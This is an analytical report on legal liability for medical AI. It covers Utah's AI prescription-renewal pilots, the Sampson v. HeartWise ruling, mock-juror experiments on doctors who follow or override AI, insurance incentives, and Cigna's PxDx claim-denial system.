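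The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the trial was already safe, since a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It noted that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the board's role was only advisory. This was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it did not address the objection to the third phase, when no doctor will see most renewals.

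Public Citizen (2026) supported the board and asked for records showing when doctors override the software. The American College of Physicians (2026) called for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. At a meeting in June, according to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026), FSMB representatives said that the organization's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and that it had not written any guidance for autonomous use. One board member complained that the discussion had started with how to do this rather than whether to do it. The board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group.

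In its May memorandum, the office had considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. It argued that ordinary practice is often no better, since doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. It acknowledged, however, that past test results matter most in managing long-term illness. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and that it record why any patients decline. The office feared that requiring either one would exclude people without a regular doctor, who may have the most to gain.

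The office also tightened the rules for some drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The man on apixaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days, with current laboratory results on file. These precautions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's claim that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. They also show what the board's doctors could contribute, since the office was responding to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards.

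The role of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is unsettled. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. Several legal scholars cited by Public Citizen think software that prescribes by itself is probably a medical device requiring federal scrutiny. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This lets the trial continue, but it does not mean the FDA has found the software safe, and the agency could still intervene. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes a bill in Congress that would allow AI to prescribe FDA-approved drugs if the state concerned had authorised it.

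### Expansion, and two ways to license AI

Utah had already signed a second agreement in March 2026, with Legion Health, whose software renews some psychiatric drugs. In October the state approved three more trials, which cover acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

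The acne trial goes further than Doctronic's because the software, from Nolla Health, writes first prescriptions. It therefore can't rely on a clinician's earlier judgement that the patient should take the drug, as Doctronic's software can when it renews one. For now, Nolla's software works under physician oversight with three stages of review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

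Two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, have also signed contracts with the state, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Their involvement could make accountability easier because a health system has patients' records and its own doctors, and an injured patient may have a better chance of collecting compensation from it than from a start-up.

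The Doctronic trial gives mixed support to the claim that responsibility limits autonomous systems more than capability does. Licensing law barred the software from renewing prescriptions, however accurate it was, until the state granted Doctronic a waiver. But seven months into the trial, a doctor was still approving every renewal, even though Doctronic had the waiver and, by its own account, insurance. The state wanted more evidence of safety before it would move to the second phase.

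Utah's waiver is temporary. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals and several possible long-term models, including AI that works under physicians and an AI licence modelled on a physician's. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who criticises Utah's approach, wants common standards for deciding when an AI system is ready to practise.

Two proposals from outside the state differ over what a regulator should approve. The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, has drafted a model law called the AI Clinical Services Act, under which the regulator would license a company as a provider. Under the AMA's governance framework for agentic AI, dated 13 October 2026, the regulator would authorise a function instead.

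Licensing the company would put it in roughly the position of a doctor. If Doctronic's software renewed the man's apixaban despite signs of bleeding, a board could investigate the company and threaten to take away its licence. The company would take the threat seriously, since losing its licence would mean losing its income. But a licence may be too broad. A doctor's licence covers far more than any one doctor does well, and the profession relies on doctors to recognise their limits. A company that renews cholesterol drugs safely may be bad at treating depression, yet have a strong commercial reason to try.

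Authorising a function would deal with that problem more directly. A regulator could withdraw permission to renew blood thinners and leave the other renewals alone. But it would have to decide when a software change requires new permission, as Doctronic's plan to approve more renewals might. Permission also does not determine who must compensate a patient when something goes wrong. The AMA has addressed that question in separate proposals on liability.

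A law could both license a company and list the functions it may perform. Utah's agreement already comes close to this, since it names one company, one task and a fixed list of drugs. A permanent version should also require insurance that covers claims made after the company has gone out of business.

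## A death after a heart screening, and liability when software advises a doctor

Courts have not settled whether Doctronic owes its patients a duty of care, but the Alabama Supreme Court considered a similar question in 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (opinion on Justia). HeartWise's assistive software reported on patients' hearts to doctors, who were supposed to interpret the results. HeartWise defeated the negligence claim, partly because its licence left medical decisions to the doctors, but it still faced a fraud claim.

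### The screening

Josh Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died eight months earlier of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended the clinic. Its operator, Isaac Health, had a licence to offer HeartWise's screening programme of up to 31 tests.

The clinic's staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Austin, Texas, where employees typed them into the company's software. The software compared each result with fixed protocols and marked it normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise checked the report before it went back to the clinic.

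One test was a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, although the father's defect had been in the right ventricle. The software marked the measurements as normal. According to Jeffrey Saylor, one of the clinic's two doctors, nobody interpreted the images while Sampson was alive. Saylor read the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and judged it normal. A cardiologist who later testified for Sampson's widow thought the recording was too poor to interpret.

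In September a nurse practitioner went through HeartWise's report with Sampson and advised him to exercise, lose weight and stop using tobacco. His mother, who was in the room, testified that he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and that the nurse practitioner said yes. Sampson collapsed and died 17 days after the visit. The autopsy found that he died of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

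### What the court decided

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. A trial judge ruled for all the defendants in September 2022, four days before the trial was due to begin. The Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling in May 2023.

She accused the doctors and the clinic of misreading his tests and failing to refer him to a cardiologist. The Supreme Court revived these negligence allegations because the defendants had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them. It did not decide whether the doctors had been careless.

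The negligence case against HeartWise failed. HeartWise compared its programme to an X-ray, which a doctor orders, interprets and acts on. The widow's lawyers compared the company to the distributor of a vending machine that had electrocuted a child. The same court had held in that case that the distributor could owe a duty to people outside its contract, because injury to them was foreseeable. But under HeartWise's licence, Isaac Health kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded from the licence that HeartWise had undertaken to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. It was the doctors' job to interpret scans, diagnose heart disease and refer patients.

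The developer, HeartWise, escaped liability partly because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, the reason given in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The court accepted that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and said HeartWise would have been responsible for mistyped data or inaccurate protocols, but the widow had alleged neither. She also did not allege that HeartWise designed the programme negligently, and her own experts did not say so. Her cardiologist testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a man of 29 through it. He said more than once that he was not criticising HeartWise.

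Alabama's malpractice statute was another obstacle. Both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a healthcare provider under it. The court held that the alleged errors were errors of medical care, so HeartWise could not be at fault for them. The ruling helps any developer whose contract leaves diagnosis to the customer, even if the customer relies heavily on the software. Sampson, for example, got his clean bill of health at an appointment held to discuss HeartWise's report.

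The fraud allegation concerned HeartWise's advertising. In court the company said that it offered screening, not diagnosis, but in its brochure it had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions that included heart disease. HeartWise argued that Sampson had followed his sister's advice, and he had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from her. But his mother testified that the family had looked at the company's website together before he decided to go. The majority thought a jury could believe that the website helped persuade him, and sent the claim back to the trial court. It did not consider whether the advertising was false or had caused his death, because HeartWise had raised those points too late. A similar claim against the clinic failed because it rested on a sign and brochure that Sampson saw only after arriving for his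 tests.

A developer can therefore reduce its risk of liability by describing its product as an aid to doctors, but it may lose some of that protection if it promises patients more. The ruling also leaves room for a better-prepared negligence claim. HeartWise's protocols were fixed, so an expert could have checked Sampson's measurements against them. It would be much harder to prove that a system trained on data had misjudged a particular patient's heart.

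### What a doctor risks by following AI

Most of the blame in Sampson's case was aimed at the doctors, and malpractice law gives doctors a reason to be wary of unusual advice from software. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out eight situations, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. The last column below, added to their table, assumes that following AI has become the standard of care.

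| AI's advice | Right or wrong | Doctor | Patient | Doctor liable now? | Liable if following AI is the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No | No |
| Standard | Right | Rejects | Harmed | Yes | Yes |
| Standard | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | No | No |
| Standard | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No | No |
| Unusual | Right | Follows | Unharmed | No | No |
| Unusual | Right | Rejects | Harmed | No | Yes |
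| Unusual | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Yes | No |
| Unusual | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | No | No |

Under current law, a doctor who gives standard care is never liable in these situations, even when the AI correctly recommends something better. Suppose the software recommends an unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. If the doctor follows it, 90 patients benefit, but the other ten are harmed and may have good malpractice claims. If the doctor gives all 100 the standard treatment, 90 do worse than they could have, but none has a good claim. The safest way for doctors to avoid liability is therefore to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which can catch their lapses but can't improve on standard practice.

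The table simplifies the law. Several treatments may be acceptable for the same condition, and a doctor who records a good reason for an unusual choice may persuade a jury that it was reasonable. Researchers have also tested in experiments whether jurors judge doctors this way. The table also covers only what happens after the AI gives its advice, whereas the widow's cardiologist objected to the clinic's decision to use HeartWise's programme on Sampson at all.

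If following AI became the standard of care, doctors would be safest following it every time. The ten patients harmed by unusual advice would then have no malpractice claim against the doctor. Courts are more likely to expect a competent doctor to consult the software and then judge whether to follow it. That rule would be better for patients, but doctors could be sued whether or not they followed the advice. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a JAMA Health Forum brief that warns of such a "no-win" position, in which doctors must rely on opaque tools while remaining fully accountable. In a brief on state policy, the AMA also treats liability for using AI and liability for failing to use it as open questions.

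The standard may already be shifting as more doctors use AI. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 81% of American physicians use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. But that figure counts any professional use, and 70% of physicians see AI as a way to automate the tasks that contribute to burnout. Using AI to write up notes does not show that competent doctors follow its advice on diagnoses. In the same survey, 88% were concerned about losing skills. Doctors who lose skills will be less able to tell when to reject the software's advice.

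### Who pays under the contract

A patient can sue both the clinic and the software's maker, but a contract between those two may determine who finally pays. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and holds the maker responsible for 70% of it. An indemnification clause could require the clinic to reimburse the maker for that $700,000.

Other terms limit what the clinic can recover from the maker. In a disclaimer, the maker declines to promise that the product is accurate or suitable for a particular use. A cap might limit the maker's liability to one year's fees, so a clinic that paid $50,000 a year could recover no more than that, however large the judgement against it. Such terms generally do not bind the patient, who never signed the contract, but she may receive less than the court awarded if the clinic runs out of money.

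A large hospital group may be able to negotiate these terms, while a two-doctor clinic probably has to accept them or do without the product. This difference supports the AMA's objection to vendors' indemnification clauses. But banning these clauses would not guarantee that makers pay, because a patient would still have to prove a claim against the maker.

A malpractice policy normally covers a doctor's careless treatment of a patient, including careless reliance on software, unless the policy excludes it. But many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder accepted by contract, so a clinic that promised to cover a software maker's losses could have to pay them itself.

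Insurers have also begun to exclude AI more directly. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. These exclusions were not written for medical malpractice, but malpractice insurers could adopt similar wording. By contrast, Armilla has sold cover since 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI products that perform worse than expected.

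### When a safer tool costs a clinic more

These terms can make a clinic worse off for using a tool that protects its patients. For example, a clinic might handle 10,000 cases a year and make 40 harmful errors. If one error in ten leads to a successful claim, the clinic faces four claims a year. It pays the first $25,000 of each, or $100,000 in total, and its insurer pays the rest.

A new tool would cut the errors to 20 and the claims to two. It would also save the clinic $200,000 a year in staff time, after the licence fee. But the insurer charges the same premium and excludes any case in which the clinic used the tool, and the contract makes the clinic responsible for all damages.

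If the average claim is D dollars, the clinic's yearly cost is 2D − 200,000 dollars with the tool and 100,000 dollars without it. The two costs are equal when D is 150,000, and above that refusing the tool is cheaper.

| Average claim | Clinic's cost without the tool | With the tool, clinic pays damages | With the tool, maker pays damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | Saves $200,000 |
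| $150,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Saves $200,000 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | Saves $200,000 |

If claims average $400,000, the clinic saves $500,000 a year by refusing the tool, and 20 more patients suffer a harmful error. The tool halves the errors, but the clinic refuses it because the insurer would pay most of the cost of the extra errors.

If the maker pays the damages and doesn't raise its price, the clinic is $300,000 a year better off with the tool, whatever the size of the claims. But the maker expects to pay $800,000 a year in damages and will probably raise its price. The clinic would accept an increase of up to $300,000 a year, which covers two claims only if they average $150,000 or less, the same threshold as before.

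The insurer can afford to break this deadlock. With claims of $400,000, it pays $1.5 million a year if the clinic refuses the tool and nothing if the clinic adopts it. If it cut the premium by $600,000, the clinic could pay the maker an extra $800,000 and still be better off than without the tool. But an insurer may have too little experience with a new tool to offer that discount, and it may set premiums mainly by specialty and location. So getting the maker to accept liability may not be enough unless the premium also falls.

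The maker does have an advantage in bearing the risk. A clinic that averages two claims a year will face five or more about once every 20 years, if the claims are independent. At $400,000 each, five claims would cost $2 million, which could bankrupt a small practice. A maker with 500 such customers would expect about 1,000 claims a year, and its total would vary proportionally much less than a single clinic's. However, one faulty update could harm patients at all 500 clinics at once. Insurers have reason to fear such a loss, because selling more policies does not spread the risk.

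### Who wants whom to pay

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA argued in a late October brief that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. In November, the AMA requested legal protection for doctors who use AI products as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants injured patients to seek compensation from makers and vendors, and possibly from health systems that require doctors to use a product, rather than through malpractice claims against the doctor. The AMA also wants AI companies to be required to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

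The AMA has a strong case when a doctor cannot spot the error. A triage system might misjudge how ill a patient is without the doctor knowing, or software might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. The AMA's case is much weaker when the doctor could have spotted the error, as Sampson's doctors could have by looking at his ultrasound images. The doctors might not have qualified for protection anyway if the programme was intended for people in their fifties.

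A legal shield could also leave some patients with nobody to sue. If Sampson's doctors had been immune, his widow could have sued only HeartWise and the clinic, and she had no evidence that HeartWise's software had made a mistake. Insurance does not help a patient who cannot prove a claim. If legislators excuse doctors from liability for certain harms, they should make another party liable for them, without requiring the patient to find the fault in the software. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes part of the way by expressly treating software as a product.

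Hospitals generally agree with the AMA that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring their systems, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". They have less reason to support the AMA's proposal to hold hospitals responsible when they require staff to use a product. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed's position concerns regulation rather than compensation, but any monitoring that makers avoid would probably fall to hospitals.

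Developers can use HeartWise's argument that their products are tools and doctors make the decisions. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, the RISE Act, would have written a version of that argument into federal law. It offered AI developers immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products, provided that the developers disclosed how the products worked and where they fell short. The professionals would have remained responsible for their advice. The AMA's proposal would instead shift liability toward developers.

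Lawyers for injured patients have reason to oppose immunity for either side. Alicia Sampson's lawyers sued everyone involved and argued that a company should owe a duty to any patient its mistakes could foreseeably injure. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama court was more cautious, but it said HeartWise would have been responsible for inaccurate protocols.

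The dispute is sharper over AI agents, which can act without a doctor's approval. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control the agents and be accountable for them. He says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that the healthcare provider is currently liable in most states, and that health systems are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks. He thinks Doctronic's insurance may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some of the liability.

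The share of doctors using AI more than doubled in three years without the liability protection the AMA wants, so liability does not seem to have held back assistive systems very much, at least for routine work. The AMA maintains that worries about liability make doctors hesitate to adopt AI, but it has an interest in saying so because it is lobbying to reduce that liability. The standoff over agents is better evidence that liability holds back autonomous systems. But Anderson says hospitals also fear that agents will act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information, so a promise from developers to pay for any harm might not be enough to persuade them.

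## Experiments on how jurors judge doctors who use AI

A doctor's liability risk from using AI depends partly on how jurors would react. In their incentive table, Price, Gerke and Cohen assume that a doctor who gives standard care is safe from liability, even if the software correctly recommended something better. Too few malpractice cases involving medical AI have reached court to test this, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge doctors in vignettes, or short invented cases. The results suggest that jurors consider both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor followed the software.

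### Accepting or rejecting a dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an online experiment from March 2020 in which about 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an approved AI system that recommended chemotherapy doses. The system advised either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one five times as large. Her doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. Each participant read one of the four versions, and the patient came to harm in all of them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher score means a lower risk of liability.

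*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023 and with German doctors in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the average rating in each group.

| AI's advice | Doctor | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
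| Unusual | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Accepts | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Rejects | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the software's advice. In 2020, the software's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points. A doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the software's advice therefore scored higher than one who gave the standard dose against its advice, which is the opposite of what the incentive table predicts.

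Among Americans in 2023, the software's support raised ratings by only 0.42 points, and choosing the standard dose raised them by 0.29. Participants no longer clearly distinguished between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would strengthen as AI became more common, but these results suggest the opposite. However, the studies also used different samples and question wording, so public attitudes may not have changed much.

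The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely on independent medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the laypeople and thought it as reasonable to follow unusual advice as standard advice. However, only 248 doctors remained in the analysis, all from four university hospitals, and they may not resemble the experts courts appoint.

Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 people, about a third of those who finished, for failing comprehension checks. The later study excluded nearly half of its American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. A court cannot remove jurors for misunderstanding the facts. The 2020 results still held when the researchers included the excluded people. A bigger difficulty is that participants gave ratings, not verdicts, and nobody knows what rating would correspond to a finding of negligence.

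### Scans that the software flagged or cleared

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues asked people more directly whether they would side with the patient. They published their experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. It had 1,334 American participants, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In one case a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that AI software had found what the radiologist missed or had also missed it, and some of these also read how often the software made mistakes.

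Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports how participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was used, just over 56% sided with the patient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half did, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake.

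Telling participants about the software's error rates helped the radiologists. When the software had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein says people also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI once they know that it isn't perfect.

The software's error rate determines whether this sympathy is justified. Suppose software reads 10,000 scans, 200 of which show bleeding, and flags 180 of those along with 490 healthy scans. Almost three in four flags are then false alarms, so radiologists routinely have to dismiss them. A jury should know this before it blames a radiologist for dismissing a flag.

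The all-clears are easier to misread. The software clears 9,330 scans and is wrong about 20 of them, or 0.2%. This figure is low mainly because bleeding is rare. Even a useless program that cleared every scan would be wrong only 2% of the time. A juror who overlooks this might conclude that any bleed missed by such a reliable program must have been very hard to see. The share of bleeds the software misses, 10% in this example, is more informative, and the patient's lawyer should make sure jurors hear it.

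Bernstein's team then tested whether it matters if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old whose brain scan the software had correctly flagged for bleeding. The radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse, and was left with permanent brain damage. Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the software's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the software and then with it.

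When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. The true difference probably lies between 11 and 33 percentage points. The second group was more lenient even though the radiologist had missed the bleed twice. They may have given credit for extra care or for forming an independent opinion, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also did not test whether a second reading helps when the software misses the bleed too.

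Double reading takes extra time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy such software. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the researchers suggest radiology practices weigh efficiency against the effect on liability. Practices should also find out whether reading first without AI catches more bleeds, since double reading doesn't help patients if it only makes radiologists look better to jurors.

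### Blame when no doctor is involved

An autonomous system changes whom people can blame. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with about 300 and 600 people, mostly in the United Kingdom. Participants rated how responsible a hospital was for harm to a patient and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action against it. In the smaller experiment, the hospital's average responsibility score was 5.80 when AI acted alone, 5.10 when a doctor worked with AI, and 4.67 when a doctor worked alone.

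The larger experiment compared three ways for a doctor and AI to work together:

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| Doctor and AI, "autonomous" | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| Doctor and AI, "sequential" | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| Doctor and AI, "interactive" | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

Only interactive work clearly reduced the hospital's responsibility compared with AI alone. For legal action, even interactive work fell just short of a clear improvement over AI alone. Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, which took part in the research, distinguishes between doctors who actively collaborate with AI and doctors who simply rely on it. If patients react in the same way, a hospital gains little protection from having a doctor sign what the software produces.

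These results give hospitals a reason to hesitate over autonomous systems, however accurate they are, because the same injury may bring more complaints. But Choi and colleagues measured only how much people blamed the hospital, so they cannot show whether removing the doctor increases the total blame or shifts the doctor's share to the hospital. People may also be much more willing to sue over an imagined injury than over a real one, when they would have to find a lawyer.

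Surveys suggest that most people still blame the doctor for errors made with the help of software. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey that allowed several answers, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. Doctors are more inclined to divide the blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's error and another 41% preferred to divide it between radiologist and manufacturer. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents held the clinician solely responsible, and none held the developer solely responsible.

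Little is known about how people's views of who is responsible change as software becomes more autonomous. Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, plan to ask about 300 Romanian adults to divide responsibility among the surgeon, the hospital, the developer and unavoidable uncertainty. Their four scenarios range from software that analyses images to software that plans facial surgery, with the surgeon changing little of the plan. They expect blame to move from the surgeon to the developer, but had collected no data when they published their study plan in September 2026.

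### From vignettes to verdicts

Real jurors have a harder task than these participants. KevinMD's *Why juries struggle with medical malpractice cases* (2026) describes a verdict sheet on which jurors had to decide whether the physician's conduct fell below the standard of care, whether it caused the harm, and what percentage of the blame each party deserved. The vignettes settled the question of cause in advance. A real jury might agree that a radiologist was careless but decide that the patient would have died anyway.

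The participants also heard no rival experts and did not discuss the case with anyone. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both dosing experiments, acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that liability also depends on expert testimony and on how jurors interact. An expert who explained why the radiologist reasonably dismissed the flag, or who showed jurors a bleed that anyone should have seen, could matter more than the software.

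Jury discussion could turn a moderate difference between individual jurors' opinions into a large difference in verdicts. Suppose that twelve jurors form their opinions independently and the initial majority always wins. If each has a 53% chance of siding with the patient, as in the double-reading group, the patient starts with a majority on about 47% of juries, and another 22% are tied. If each has a 75% chance, the patient starts with a majority on about 95%.

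Most claims settle before a jury hears them, but the experiments still matter because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. A patient's lawyer who can prove that the software found the bleed will ask for more money. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the two dosing studies used the same cancer case and shared several researchers, and Bernstein's team used the same brain bleed twice. Independent teams need to test other illnesses and use longer, more realistic mock trials.

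### Whether to override the software

The experiments suggest that doctors take a legal risk when they reject standard advice and gain no clear protection when they reject unusual advice. But as Tobia and colleagues point out, the risk of liability also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Suppose that every injured patient sues, and that a doctor would lose half of the cases after following the software but three-quarters after overriding it. If the software's advice carries a 12% risk of harm and the doctor's alternative carries 6%, overriding the software is better for both the patient and the doctor, whose chance of losing a lawsuit falls from 6% to 4.5%.

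The doctor's and patient's interests diverge when the doctor's alternative is only slightly better than the software's advice. If the alternative carries a 9% risk of harm, overriding the software gives the doctor a 6.75% chance of losing a lawsuit. Following the advice is then legally safer for the doctor, though it harms three more patients in every hundred. In general, overriding lowers the doctor's legal risk only if it reduces the risk of harm by more than a third.

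In stroke care, deferring to the software can be dangerous too. If a radiologist accepts a false alarm for bleeding, a patient with a blocked artery may not get a drug that would have dissolved the clot. Automation bias already inclines radiologists to accept such alarms, and fear of a lawsuit could make them more likely to do so.

### Whether to keep the software's findings

Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the scans, according to *Radiologist burnout*. In a lawsuit over a missed abnormality, these records could help the hospital if the software also missed it, or the patient if the software flagged it and the radiologist dismissed the warning.

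Bernstein's brain-bleed results allow a rough calculation of which effect is larger. If the software flagged a share q of the missed bleeds that lead to lawsuits, about (50 + 25q)% of jurors would side with the patients, compared with 56% if nobody mentioned AI. The two percentages are equal when q is about a quarter. Hospitals buy the software to catch what radiologists miss, so the true share may well be higher. If it is, a hospital that thinks only about lawsuits would have a reason not to keep the findings, or to keep only those that agree with its doctors.

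Deleting the AI's results could easily backfire. None of these experiments tested how jurors react when a hospital used AI but kept no record of the result, and jurors might assume that the missing result would have hurt the hospital's case. A judge may also penalise a hospital that destroys evidence after it has reason to expect a lawsuit. If the same version of the software still exists, the patient's expert could run it again on the stored scan.

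Hospitals can also use the findings outside court to see how often their radiologists dismiss correct warnings and which kinds of abnormality they dismiss. A stored flag could show the woman with the missed tumour that someone received a warning and rejected it. Because hospitals may benefit from losing such evidence, regulators should require them to keep it.

Radiologists would be in a fairer position if the record also included their reasons for dismissing an alarm. In the example of 10,000 scans, writing a one-minute note on each of the 490 false alarms would take about eight hours. Radiologists would also have written a note whenever they wrongly dismissed a real bleed, so jurors could read what they thought at the time.

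## Insurance denials signed by doctors, and what human review catches

The radiologists in those experiments had at least looked at the scan before they disagreed with the software. In two lawsuits about human review, a person's check of an AI output, groups of American patients allege that the doctors responsible for their insurance denials did much less. The insurers had promised that doctors would decide, but the patients say software did. Neither case has reached trial.

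### Cigna's PxDx system

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed a letter saying the test was not medically necessary. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

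Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular diagnoses. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares each bill with the list and sends mismatches to a medical director, who can sign the denials in batches. According to internal documents that the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for two months.

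The system also made small bills worth refusing. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which required a nurse and then a doctor to review the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million.

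Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that PxDx was designed to speed up payment. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". But the review Cigna describes was limited. Its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Cigna does not mention the patient's medical record. If that is all the doctors had, they would have learned little from a longer look that the software had not already checked.

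Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients pursue an appeal that far, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial at all.

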